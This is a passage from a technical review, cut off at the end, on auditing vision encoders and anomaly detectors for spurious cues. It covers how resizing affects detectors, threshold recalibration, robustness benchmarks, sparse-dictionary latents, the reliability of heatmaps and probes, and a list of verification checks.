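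The choice of distance matters because it changes how much speckle contributes to the score. In the same example, speckle makes up 95% of the defective picture's score with absolute differences, 54% with squares and less than 1% with fourth powers. The measured losses in F1 followed that order, at 0.19, 0.12 and 0.08. If speckle were the only cause, fourth powers should have prevented nearly all of the loss, so something else must also have contributed, perhaps antialiasing weakening the defects themselves.

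Kauffmann and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for PatchCore's worst result, a fall in F1 from 0.89 to 0.64 on toothbrushes. They think antialiasing weakened the thin bent bristles so much that the pretrained network no longer detected them. If so, the much stronger blur should have lowered F1 further, but it raised F1 to 0.98 on the antialiased pictures. A mismatch between the training pictures and the new ones fits these results better, because the blur makes the two kinds of picture nearly alike.

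### Is this a Clever Hans effect?

The case resembles a Clever Hans effect in that part of the score came from irrelevant detail, the test results did not reveal the problem, and a harmless change made the detector fail. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists anomaly detection among the tasks in which Clever Hans behaviour occurs, but notes that people seldom define the term formally.

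However, high frequencies poorly fit the definition of a spurious cue as something that accompanies the right answer. Images of defect-free items also contain speckle and wood grain, so neither helps to distinguish them from images of defective ones. Removing the copyright tag stopped the horse classifier from recognising a horse, whereas blurring away fine detail made D2Neighbors slightly more accurate. High frequencies raised the anomaly scores, but there is little evidence that they produced the right answers.

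The LRP explanations could not show whether the detector uses high frequencies to find defects, because LRP explains the size of a score, not the gap between the scores of defective and sound pictures. The study averages its frequency profiles over defective pictures only. An auditor should compare them with the same profiles for sound pictures. If high frequencies contribute 300 points to both, they raise all the scores without affecting the ranking. If they contribute 300 points to defective pictures and 100 to sound ones, the detector uses them to find defects, and the auditor can then check whether they come from the defects themselves or from another difference, such as lighting.

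The resizing result is better described as ordinary sensitivity to image processing than as a Clever Hans effect. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) found that common software libraries resize images inconsistently, which changes the activations inside a standard image network. Under either description, a good score on the original test set did not show that the detector would still work after a software update.

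### Would a new threshold help?

In the speckle example, lowering the threshold from 536 to 360 would separate the pictures perfectly again. Kauffmann and colleagues did not report results with a new threshold, or an AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. But given the make-up of the test sets, resetting the threshold would have recovered much of the lost F1.

MVTec AD has many more defective test images than defect-free ones. The pill category, for example, has 141 defective images and 26 defect-free ones. A detector that flagged every pill would have an F1 of 0.92, the same as D2Neighbors with the original resizing. Flagging every image in all five categories would give an average F1 of 0.88. Since a low enough threshold flags everything, lowering the threshold could have given D2Neighbors at least 0.88 after the resizing changed, instead of 0.80.

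D2Neighbors missed 4% of defects with an F1 of 0.92, which implies that it also flagged something like half of the defect-free pictures. The F1 therefore overstates how good the original detector was, and recovering that score would not by itself make the detector useful on a production line.

Resetting a threshold requires only sound pictures from the new setup, but possibly many. A simple rule sets the threshold at the highest score among n sound pictures. The chance that more than 1% of future sound pictures will exceed it is 0.99ⁿ, which is 22% for 150 pictures and falls below 5% only at 299. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) adds that such guarantees hold only while the scoring pipeline stays fixed. Changing the resizing method breaks that condition.

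Operators may also not notice when they need a new threshold. A change that raises scores causes false alarms, which someone will investigate. Smoother pictures lowered the scores, so the detector missed defects while the line would have seemed to run well. Monitoring the average score for falls as well as rises would catch both kinds of change.

### Current detectors under changed conditions

A new threshold cannot help if the change damages the ranking of the pictures. Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, measured this with AUROC for eight detectors. In one test they altered pictures artificially with noise, blur, shadows and colour changes. In another they used AeBAD, a set of photographs of aircraft engine blades in which the background, lighting or camera angle really changed. Results for four of the detectors were:

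| Detector | Three datasets, unaltered | Same, with artificial changes | AeBAD, same conditions | AeBAD, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 91.6 | 74.4 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| RD4AD | 90.7 | 48.6 | 80.7 | 77.0 |
| MMR | 91.2 | 65.2 | 84.8 | 81.8 |
| GLASS | 86.3 | 55.9 | 72.7 | 55.6 |

The artificial changes did far more damage to most detectors than the real ones. One likely reason is that each picture received one or two randomly chosen alterations, according to the supplement to *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*. A noisy picture of a defect-free part could then score higher than a clean picture of a defective one, and no single threshold can correct that. Resizing affected every picture in the same way, so it should have harmed the ranking less. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) also cites a warning from another benchmark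 that robustness to artificial changes may not carry over to real ones.

The AeBAD results are also a reason for caution when comparing benchmarks. PatchCore scores 99.1 on MVTec AD and about 70 on AeBAD, but it scored only 71.9 on AeBAD even when the conditions matched those in training, so most of the gap reflects a harder task rather than a change in conditions. The same caution applies to MVTec AD 2, which includes transparent objects, tiny defects and changes in lighting. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best methods averaged below 60% on AU-PRO, a measure of how well a detector outlines defects.

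Correcting the features can partly restore detection under new conditions. *SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026) takes up to eight defect-free images from the new conditions and finds, at each position, the directions in which their features differ. It then removes those directions from both the stored and the new features. This raised PatchCore's AUROC on MVTec AD 2 from 68.7 to 83.6, but on VisA, a benchmark without deliberate changes in conditions, AUROC fell from 94.3 to 93.9. Because the method treats all variation among the defect-free images as a nuisance, it could also remove variation that would reveal a defect.

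Defects and changes in imaging have similar effects on a pretrained network's features. In *NFAD*, Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026) changed the brightness, colour and background of normal pictures and recorded the 32 directions, out of 768, in which the features moved most. On AeBAD, these directions held 42.0% of the squared deviation from normal in defective patches and 42.1% in sound ones, compared with 4.2% expected by chance. An auditor therefore can't tell from the direction of a deviation whether a defect or a change in lighting caused it.

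Removing all 32 directions still raised AUROC from 86.7 to 91.0 on AeBAD, because it shrank the deviations of defective and defect-free patches by similar proportions. To outline defects, Cao and colleagues removed only the directions that tend to vary across the whole image, since lighting usually affects all of it and a defect only a small area.

The choice of pretrained network may matter more under changed conditions than on standard tests. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021), which introduced PatchCore, found mostly stable results across networks. Cao and colleagues tried their correction with eight networks, and it raised AUROC by anywhere from 0.3 points with DINO to 20 points with DINOv2. Stojnić and colleagues found DINOv2 among the encoders least sensitive to camera and compression traces, so an encoder that does well on one kind of imaging change may still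 need correcting for another.

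## Finding unknown cues with sparse dictionaries

A heatmap shows where a cue lies, but the auditor still has to work out what it is, and a single heatmap doesn't show how often the encoder uses it. A colour cast over a whole photograph may not stand out on a heatmap. Measuring how much lettering contributes requires a text detector, which an auditor would use only after suspecting that lettering is a cue.

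Auditors can use a sparse dictionary to find possible cues that nobody suspected. The dictionary is a learned set of directions that combine to reconstruct an embedding, with only a few active for each input. Researchers call each direction a latent, and ideally a latent matches one concept, such as "watermark" or "red background". The auditor can then read a list of concepts, count how often each occurs, and measure how much it contributes to an output.

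Simpler tools usually work better than sparse dictionaries when the auditor already knows the cue. *Position* (2025) accepts this but argues that the dictionaries are especially good for discovering unknown concepts, including spurious correlations in models that predict health outcomes. Lee and colleagues are more cautious, noting that the dictionaries have shown promise when the spurious feature is simple but often find nothing on data unlike the training data.

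### Splitting an embedding into latents

A single number in an embedding seldom stands for a single thing. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own direction. Dictionary learning tries to recover those directions. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, the technique began as a model of how biological neurons might represent natural images. Current interest in it comes from work that extracted interpretable features from language models.

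The usual kind of sparse dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds an embedding x as

x = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ + b + ε

Each vᵢ is the direction of one latent, aᵢ is its activation for this input, b is a constant vector, and ε is the part that the dictionary fails to rebuild. A small network computes the activations by multiplying x − b by a weight table and setting negative results to zero. Training adjusts the directions and the weight table to minimise

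‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |aᵢ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt embedding. The first term rewards accuracy and the second keeps most activations at zero. A top-k autoencoder drops the second term and simply keeps the k largest activations for each input.

Suppose an X-ray encoder produces two numbers, and its dictionary has three directions: lettering (1, 0), lung shadow (0.6, 0.8) and pacemaker (−0.6, 0.8). The embedding (2.6, 0.8) equals both 2 × lettering + 1 × lung shadow and 3.2 × lettering + 1 × pacemaker. The penalty is lower for the first version, whose activations add up to 3 instead of 4.2, but both versions satisfy a top-2 rule. The active latents can therefore be wrong even when the reconstruction is accurate, and a badly chosen k can produce wrong ones.

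Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (*From What to How*, 2025) trained top-k autoencoders with 30,000 latents and k = 64 on CLIP's embeddings of the ImageNet training images. Training needs no labels and took 3 to 16 hours on one or a few GPUs, depending on the size of the CLIP model.

### Naming the latents automatically

Nobody wants to look through 30,000 latents by hand. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) named the latents of a CLIP dictionary by comparing them with the text embeddings of a large vocabulary. Dreyer and colleagues instead start from pictures:

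1. Collect the pictures that activate the latent most strongly.
2. Embed them with Mobile-CLIP, a separate and smaller CLIP model, and average the embeddings.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between this average and the text embedding of each candidate label, and subtract its similarity to an empty prompt.
4. Give the latent the label with the highest result.

If the average has a similarity of 0.28 to "graffiti", 0.21 to "freight car" and 0.18 to the empty prompt, subtracting the empty prompt's similarity gives the two labels scores of 0.10 and 0.03, so the latent is labeled "graffiti". The candidate labels were the class names of ImageNet-21k, the larger version of ImageNet. A low top score means that nothing on the list describes the pictures well.

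In a dictionary of 30,000 latents for one large CLIP model, 17,455 were active on at least 20 pictures. The procedure assigned 5,363 different labels to the dictionary's latents and fewer than 500 to principal components, the directions along which embeddings vary most.

### How much a latent contributes

A latent can be active without affecting the output. To measure its effect, Dreyer and colleagues ask how CLIP's similarity score y between a picture and a text prompt would change if the latent's activation were zero:

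Rⱼ = y − y(with aⱼ = 0) ≈ aⱼ × ∂y/∂aⱼ

The approximation, activation times gradient, gives the contributions of all the latents in one backward pass.

An older technique, the Logit Lens, compares only the latent's direction with the prompt's, ignoring how active the latent is and what else is in the picture. Suppose the prompt "pneumonia" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), like the lung shadow. The X-ray at (2.6, 0.8) then has a similarity of 0.81 to the prompt. Without its lettering it would be at (0.6, 0.8), with a similarity of 1, so the lettering contributes −0.19. Activation times gradient gives −0.13, which has the right sign. The Logit Lens gives +0.6 because the two directions overlap, which would wrongly suggest that lettering counts as evidence for pneumonia.

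Dreyer and colleagues checked the contributions with 50 pictures from each of 100 ImageNet classes. They set the ten latents with the highest contributions to zero one at a time and tracked the fall in similarity to the class name. They also started with every latent at zero and restored the most important ones first. Overall, activation times gradient gave the steepest falls and the fastest recoveries. Multiplying the activation by the Logit Lens score did about as well on deletion but often worse on restoration. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over many steps, was better when more latents were removed, but its computation grows in proportion to the number of steps.

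Ranking latents by activation alone did poorly. In the two largest CLIP models, the most active latent sometimes did not help the output at all. Averaging contributions over 500 random pictures instead of pictures of the class made every method that depends on reference pictures much worse, and the Logit Lens then performed best.

These tests show that the latents with high contributions do drive the score. They leave open whether the latents have the right names.

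### Two rules for flagging suspects

One way Dreyer and colleagues use the labels and contributions is to flag latents that contribute a lot but match no expected label. As a proxy for a large contribution, they required an average activation above 3.0 on the 20 images that activate the latent most. The flagged latents included ones for clip art, game renderings, watermarks, image captions, car logos and the shape shared by the letter O and the number 0. The rule misses a bird-feeder latent if "bird feeder" is on the list of expected labels, so for a hummingbird classifier the list should contain only parts and properties of the bird.

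The other rule flags a latent that contributes more than usual:

z = (Rⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ > 3

Here μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of the latent's contribution on reference pictures of the class. Dreyer and colleagues applied it to every fifth picture in the ImageNet training set. For each class, they looked for pictures of other things that CLIP scored nearly as high as real members, and flagged the latents responsible. Some flags arise by chance, about 86 per thousand pictures if contributions follow a bell curve and each picture has 64 active latents. The researchers therefore required at least ten activations per latent and reviewed the flagged ones by hand.

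They found 232 failure cases of four kinds:

| Kind | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Words with several meanings | 76 | "Crane" as a bird or a machine |
| Compound names | 78 | "Egyptian cat" |
| Printed text in the picture | 21 | Lettering that resembles the class name |
| Spurious correlations | 57 | Objects that often accompany the class |

Two-thirds of the cases come from the wording of the prompt and would not affect a classifier that uses only the image embeddings. Longer class descriptions helped with these cases. The chance that a real class member outscores a misleading picture rose by 13.5 points for ambiguous words and 6 points for compound names, but fell by 0.1 points for spurious correlations. Text prompts resisted spurious correlations better than linear probes did, but handled ambiguity and printed text worse.

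The three-standard-deviation rule misses cues that are common in the reference pictures. For example, the copyright tag in PASCAL VOC appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs. If the tag adds an amount c whenever it appears and nothing otherwise, its mean contribution is 0.2c and the standard deviation is 0.4c. A tagged picture is then only 2 standard deviations above the mean, so the rule does not flag it. The rule flags a cue of this kind only if it appears on fewer than 10% of the reference pictures.

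### The red hue in skin-lesion pictures

In their medical case, Dreyer and colleagues both found and corrected cues in WhyLesion-CLIP, a CLIP model for skin lesions. They trained a new dictionary on pictures from ISIC, a public archive of skin images. They then trained a linear classifier on the model's embeddings to separate melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other lesions, using 3,629 pictures of melanomas and 4,000 of other lesions.

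Two of the latents that contributed most to the classifier's output responded to a red or pink hue in the background. On average they accounted for 4.9% and 2.8% of the output. To confirm the cue, the researchers doubled the red value of every pixel, up to the maximum, and tested the classifier again:

| | Original pictures | Red added |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on melanoma | 80.5% | 59.9% |
| Accuracy on other lesions | 68.1% | 82.8% |

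The classifier had treated redness as a sign that a lesion was harmless. With the red channel doubled, it would miss about 40 of every 100 melanomas instead of about 20. The average of the two accuracies fell by only 3 points, so a developer who looked only at that number could have missed the problem. But doubling the red channel is a drastic change, and it reddens the lesion as well as the surrounding skin. The experiment shows that the classifier relies on redness. It doesn't show how many melanomas the classifier would miss under ordinary variation in lighting, or that the background alone causes the additional misses.

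For the correction, the researchers chose one of the two latents and estimated a "red" direction in the embeddings. They averaged the embeddings of the non-melanoma pictures on which the latent was strongly active, and subtracted the average embedding of the non-melanoma pictures on which it was weak. Using only non-melanoma pictures helps keep the diagnosis out of the direction. Calling the direction u, they trained a new classifier on altered embeddings

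x′ = x + α(p − 0.5)u

where p is a random number between 0 and 1, and α was 0.5. The alteration makes a linear classifier's score vary at random in proportion to the weight it puts on u, so training pushes that weight down.

Adding red to the pictures then lowered melanoma accuracy by 5.1 points instead of 20.6. Larger values of α gave more protection. In the new classifier, the red latent counted slightly towards melanoma, which Dreyer and colleagues consider valid if the redness is in the lesion itself. They changed only the classifier, so the encoder still represents the red hue, and another classifier built on it could pick up the same shortcut.

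### Rotating the axes instead of training an autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders produce latents from any data, including noise, so Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, first test whether there is any structure to find. Concepts give embeddings preferred directions, which pure noise lacks. The researchers rotate each row of the data at random to destroy any preferred directions, then compare the original with many such copies. Embeddings of ImageNet photographs differed clearly from their rotated copies, but embeddings of white-noise images did not (p = 0.62 and 0.81 on the two statistics used).

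They then find the main directions of variation with a standard matrix factorisation and rotate them together using Varimax, which favours axes on which each picture scores either high or near zero. Suppose two pictures score (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) on two axes. Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes the scores to (1, 0) and (0, 1). The sum of the scores' fourth powers rises from 1 to 2, the kind of increase Varimax is designed to produce, and each picture now belongs to one concept. The concept names come from a pool of text descriptions.

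Zhao and colleagues prove that the right rotation is unique, apart from the order and sign of the axes, if the concepts vary independently and their distributions have heavier tails than a normal distribution. The theorem does not cover the earlier example in which lettering and lung state could not be separated, because that example used normal distributions. Independence is the harder condition to meet in an audit, because a spurious cue matters only when it is correlated with a class.

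They tested the method on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Removing the background concepts raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 38.1% to 60.7%. Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 concepts gave 39.0%, so the gain came from the removal. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the gain was under one percentage point.

In these experiments the researchers already knew the cue. For Waterbirds they wrote descriptions pairing a type of bird with a type of background, and treated a concept as spurious if its best descriptions shared a background but named different birds. Still, the concepts came from the embeddings, and a person can read 50 of them in an afternoon. An earlier method, SpLiCE, builds embeddings from a fixed list of words. Zhao and colleagues prove that such a list leaves an unavoidable error if it cannot express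 the concepts the encoder uses. There may be no word for scanner noise, for example.

### Concept circuits

The methods so far look only at the final embedding. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trace concepts through the layers of a vision transformer. (They are not the team behind SimCLR.) They train cross-layer transcoders, sparse dictionaries that imitate part of the network's computation. At each layer, the latents read the input to the block that processes each patch separately, and they help rebuild the output of that block at the same layer and all later ones. The connection from latent s to a later latent t is

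w = ⟨sum of the vectors that s writes between the two layers, vector with which t reads⟩

These weights are fixed after training, so an auditor gets one map of connections for the whole network. Some large weights link latents that almost never occur together. Chen and colleagues treat these as interference, so they multiply each weight by how often the two latents are active together. When they disabled the ten concepts with the strongest adjusted connections for each of 50 ImageNet classes, CLIP's accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.22. When they chose the concepts by unadjusted weights, accuracy fell only to 0.48, and disabling random concepts did not lower it.

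To find spurious cues, they pick the latent with the most influence on a class and look for earlier latents that have a high weight to it but are rarely active with it in pictures of the class. They use pictures from three datasets to avoid depending on the bias of one. In an ImageNet classifier, this turned up graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both of which Neuhaus and colleagues had already found through hours of human inspection.

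This rule is attractive because it doesn't need a list of suspected cues, but two known examples are weak evidence for it. Chen and colleagues describe the same pattern, a high weight between latents that rarely occur together, as interference, so some of the flagged pairs may be meaningless. Under their rule, a cue that appears in most pictures of its class, like the angler with the tench, would count as a causal concept. Transcoders also describe attention, which moves information between patches, only indirectly, so they may miss attention heads that read text.

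Chen and colleagues also used circuits to correct a linear probe on Waterbirds. They disabled the concepts that appeared in the circuits for only one of the two backgrounds, which raised accuracy on waterbirds over land from 0.48 to 0.71. The same procedure with sparse autoencoders reached 0.53 and 0.56. This correction requires knowing the background of each training picture.

### Finding cues that are common

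Statistics on one class cannot separate a common cue from a core feature. But an auditor can search a whole collection for concepts that occur together more often than expected. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, do this for text. They use the latents of a language model as automatic labels, and score each pair by

log[ p(both) / (p(first) × p(second)) ] / −log p(both)

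The score is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Jiang and colleagues keep pairs that score high but whose labels have little to do with each other. In the archive of trucks and vans, half the pictures have the watermark, half show trucks, and 47.5% show a truck and have the watermark, so the score is log(1.9)/−log(0.475) = 0.86. Jiang and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.6 in one test, and this pair would be well above it.

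Researchers planted a few texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, in a collection of 1,000. The dictionary's latents revealed the combinations, while a language model given the texts directly found them in only some of ten shuffled orders. The method has not yet been tested in a comparable way on image encoders. It would also return harmless pairs, such as trucks and roads, so a person would have to sort the results.

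### When the latents mislead

Most latents are hard to interpret. Dreyer and colleagues measured clarity, the visual similarity of the images that activate a latent most strongly, and found it low for the majority. Clarity rose with activation (a correlation of 0.75), so the latents that matter most tend to be easier to interpret, but a weak cue could be encoded in a latent that isn't.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested how interpretable latents are by trying to predict their activations. A captioning model describes patches of the pictures that activate a latent. A language model proposes a concept from these descriptions and uses it to predict the latent's activation on other pictures. Across 27 combinations of dictionary, encoder and dataset, the dictionaries explained 89% to 99% of the variation in the embeddings, but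 the average correlation between predicted and actual activations ranged only from 0.02 to 0.43. Captions that leave out visual detail may account for some of the shortfall. Common measures of interpretability did not agree with this score or with each other.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found that one popular measure barely distinguished trained dictionaries from untrained ones. Two of the known failures they describe matter most here. A dictionary can split one concept among several latents, so lettering might be spread over latents for captions, watermarks and single letters, each too weak to flag. It can also merge concepts that occur together, so a watermark that nearly always accompanies trucks could end up in the "truck" latent.

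For a stricter test, they used an image generator to change one attribute of a photograph, such as a bird's breast from plain to spotted, and checked whether the matching latents switched on. With top-k dictionaries trained on bird pictures, agreement with human annotations improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply as the dictionaries grew, so they recommend moderate sizes. Their largest dictionary had 4,096 latents and they used far fewer pictures than ImageNet has, so their results don't show that 30,000 latents is too many for Dreyer and colleagues' purpose.

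The dictionary also depends on how researchers train it. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the autoencoder with sparse coding and measures agreement between training runs on a CLIP model. The plain version scored 0.84 on one measure of agreement, but only a quarter of its entries were usable and 9,270 were duplicates. The full version scored 0.78 and had only one duplicate. An auditor can train the dictionary more than once and give more weight to the entries that reappear.

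Automatic labels have their own bias because they come from another CLIP model. If a latent responds to book covers with the word "lion" on them, a labelling model that recognises printed text may well label it "lion", and the cue would be mistaken for a core feature. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The simplest protection is to look at the images that activate any latent that contributes a lot, even if its label looks right.

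A dictionary can only contain what appears in its training pictures. ImageNet has few X-rays, so a dictionary trained on it would probably have no latent for a hospital's lettering. Dreyer and colleagues could find the red hue because they trained a separate dictionary on pictures of skin lesions. An auditor can likewise train a dictionary on unlabelled pictures from the intended use, but it will still miss cues that first appear later, such as those introduced by a new scanner.

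## Checking that an explanation is right

Heatmaps, similarity explanations and sparse dictionaries give an auditor suspects, and acting on a wrong one has a cost. Someone who strips text features out of an encoder also makes it worse at reading signs. The auditor should therefore confirm a cue before anyone acts on it. The statement "the encoder relies on the lettering" can mean any of three things:

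- A probe can decode the cue, meaning that it can tell from the embedding whether the lettering is there.
- The model uses the cue, so changing only the lettering changes the similarity score or the downstream prediction.
- Using the cue causes errors on inputs that the model will actually meet.

Each of these claims requires separate evidence. Suppose an encoder produces two numbers per X-ray, one that is 0.1 if the film carries lettering and 0 if not, and another that is 3 for a diseased lung. A probe can detect the lettering perfectly, but when two diseased patients both have lettering on their films, the lettering contributes only 0.01 to a dot-product similarity of 9.01. A model can also use a cue harmlessly, as when a logo raises the score of a truck picture that the classifier would have labelled correctly anyway.

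### Heatmaps can highlight a watermark that the model ignores

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether heatmaps show what a model has learned. They took 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and made three training sets. In one, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another, it appeared on half of each, and in the last it never appeared. They then tested every model on all three kinds of data. The scores are AUROC, in percent:

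| Watermark in training | Tested with it mostly on dogs | Tested with it equally common | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Equally common | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Absent | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

Models trained with an informative watermark used it and lost 13 points when it stopped predicting the class, while those trained with an uninformative one did about equally well on all three tests.

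The researchers then applied five attribution methods, including LRP with the settings that had exposed the copyright tag in the horse pictures. They divided the average importance of the watermarked pixels by the average over the whole picture. The ratio was about 2 when a test picture had the watermark and about 1 when it did not, however the model had been trained. Whether the test picture had the watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training accounted for only 2% to 3%. Models trained on pictures without watermarks gave the watermark the most importance. An edge-detection filter, which uses no trained model, produced similar maps.

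A second experiment used the lightness of whole pictures as the cue for telling animals from vehicles. Breaking the link between lightness and class cut AUROC from 96.8 to 64.3, so the models had learned to use the cue. Yet four of the five explanation methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of how the models were trained.

Explanations can also depend on how a computer stores colours. Clark and colleagues repeated the watermark experiment with white stored as 0 and black as 1, which changes nothing in the picture and hardly affected accuracy. Two of the methods now gave the watermark less importance than they gave the same area without it, so they were responding partly to the size of the pixel values.

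White lettering on the dark edge of an X-ray has sharp edges and large pixel values, so a heatmap may well highlight it even if the model ignores it. Explanations of similarity, such as BiLRP, could magnify the problem. If an embedding were a single number and each film's heatmap gave the lettering twice the average importance, the links between the lettering on one film and the lettering on the other would get four times the average. But Clark and colleagues tested only classifiers, so the size of this effect in BiLRP is unknown.

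A heatmap can also highlight pixels that a model uses to cancel out a watermark. Suppose pixel A shows a dog with strength 3 under a watermark of strength 2, and pixel B shows only the watermark. A model that computes A − B gets 5 − 2 = 3. Attribution gives pixel B a value of −2, even though the output would still be 7 − 4 = 3 if the watermark had strength 4. Removing pixel B to correct the model would make it worse, because its output would then change with the watermark.

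### How much information is left in a heatmap

The study covers only one type of convolutional network with default settings, and it takes absolute values, which hide whether the watermark counted for or against a class. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also found that heatmaps contain more information than people tend to notice. They trained 100 models that relied on a planted cue and 100 that did not, using simple drawn shapes. A classifier given only heatmaps from models not used in its training told the two groups apart 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

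People did less well in a study by Adebayo and colleagues, in which 200 participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Those who did not know about a possible cue did not reliably reject the flawed model with any of the explanations offered. Among those who knew, only users of a concept-based method rejected it.

These results are compatible with Clark and colleagues' findings, because heatmaps from clean and flawed models can differ systematically even when the flawed model's heatmap is not brighter at the cue. An auditor cannot tell from a single heatmap of a single downloaded encoder whether the encoder is clean or flawed. The horse classifier's reliance on its copyright tag is still well established, because the researchers also cut out the tag and pasted it elsewhere.

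### Concept directions that track something else

Another way to look for a cue is to collect pictures with and without it and train a linear probe to separate their embeddings. The probe's weights give a direction that is meant to stand for the concept, but the probe's accuracy doesn't show that it does. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested this with a ResNet-50 and 148 concepts such as "horse". For each concept they trained an ordinary probe and collected pictures that it wrongly flagged, such as fields without horses. They then trained a second probe with those pictures as its positive examples. The second probes were trained without any correctly labelled positive examples, but their average accuracy at detecting the real concepts was 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes.

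The two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". Some of that similarity comes from the method, because the ordinary probe chose the other probe's examples. The accuracy result is stronger evidence, and it means that a good score doesn't show which feature the probe found. The researchers suggest testing probes on hard examples and altered pictures, and checking whether the direction responds where the object is in the image. Probes that took account of location generally matched their concepts better.

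Testing concepts one at a time causes a related error. Suppose one number in an embedding records only the patient's sex, and income has a correlation of 0.5 with sex. Tested alone, income accounts for 25% of the variation in that number, but it accounts for none once the analysis includes sex.

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) analyses all the listed concepts together with the outcome the model predicts. The method finds combinations of concepts that vary with a layer's activations, and divides the variance among the concepts. When concepts explain some of the same variance, ICON assigns the shared part to the strongest one. It also reports how much variance none of the concepts explains.

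Rane and colleagues added the image of a microscope lens to skin-cancer pictures. They audited a model trained without the lens, varying the correlation between lens and melanoma in the audit pictures from 0.30 to 0.94. The importance that a linear probe assigned to the lens rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total for all concepts, while ICON assigned it less than 1% in the last two layers. Across models trained with the lens on an increasing share of melanomas, the importance ICON assigned to it at the output rose from about 0% to 43%.

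The researchers also audited a model that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where chance was 50%. ICON identified sex as the cue. When they retrained the model on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. In a model that predicts age from brain scans, a probe ranked employment status and sex highest after age, but a statistical test found no dependence of the predictions on either one after accounting for age and the other concepts tested.

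ICON can't find a concept that nobody listed, and it captures only linear relationships. Its rule for shared variance reduces false alarms but could hide a real cue that nearly always appears with a stronger one. In the archive of trucks and vans, for example, the watermark and the class share most of their variance, so an auditor should collect pictures that break the usual pairing of watermark and class. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming the concepts ICON flags with separate tests.

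### Dictionary entries that mix two features

Sparse dictionaries don't need a list of concepts, but they can mix concepts together if too few latents are allowed per input. In the archive, 475 of the 500 trucks have the watermark. Suppose that an embedding is (1, 1) for a truck with the watermark and (1, 0) for one without. A dictionary with the pure directions "truck" and "watermark" rebuilds every embedding exactly if it may use two latents. If it may use only one, it loses either the truck or the watermark on 475 pictures, and the average squared error is 0.95. A single mixed direction, (1, 1), rebuilds those 475 exactly and has an average error of only 0.025, so training will favor it.

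Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed the same effect in artificial data with 50 known features, about 11 of them active at a time. A dictionary limited to 5 active latents mixed correlated features and had a reconstruction error of 2.73. A dictionary containing the true features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit, so selecting the dictionary with the lower error would have meant rejecting the correct one. Features that seldom occur together were also mixed, but with a negative sign. Allowing too many active latents also caused mixing, though some latents stayed correct.

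An auditor who switched off a mixed "watermark" latent would also remove part of the truck. To avoid this, the researchers propose training dictionaries at several sparsity levels and measuring the average similarity between the directions in each dictionary. In the artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the true sparsity level. In the language model Gemma-2-2b, the method's result matched the level at which the latents worked best for classification. The researchers did not test image encoders, so it is not known whether the 64 active latents in the CLIP dictionaries described earlier were too few.

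Lee and colleagues add that changing one latent often affects several behaviours, or affects similar inputs differently. They also describe a latent for refusing requests that researchers found using chat-formatted text but that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

### Five checks

1. Run a planted-cue test, which means adding or removing the cue in the inputs and measuring how the outputs change. Adebayo and colleagues took inputs without the cue that a model did not assign to the cue's class, added the cue, and counted how many switched to that class. They called a model reliant on the cue if more than 85% switched and normal if fewer than 10% did. For an encoder without a classifier, the auditor can measure the change in similarity scores or nearest neighbours.

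2. Repeat the explanation on an untrained model. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) describes a version in which researchers replace the weights of a network's last layers with random numbers and compare the heatmaps before and after. If the map hardly changes, it says little about what the network learned. Passing this check is weak evidence, because Clark and colleagues' clean models were trained and still highlighted the watermark. A trained model that never met the cue is a better control where one exists.

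3. Add a control cue of equal visibility, such as random letters in place of a hospital's marker, with the same size, brightness and position. If the marker changes 30 of 100 predictions and the random letters change 25, most of the effect has nothing to do with that hospital. Removal needs a control too. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, notes that such tests depend on the size of the altered regions and on what replaces them.

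4. Choose the pairs to explain at random, in the way described earlier.

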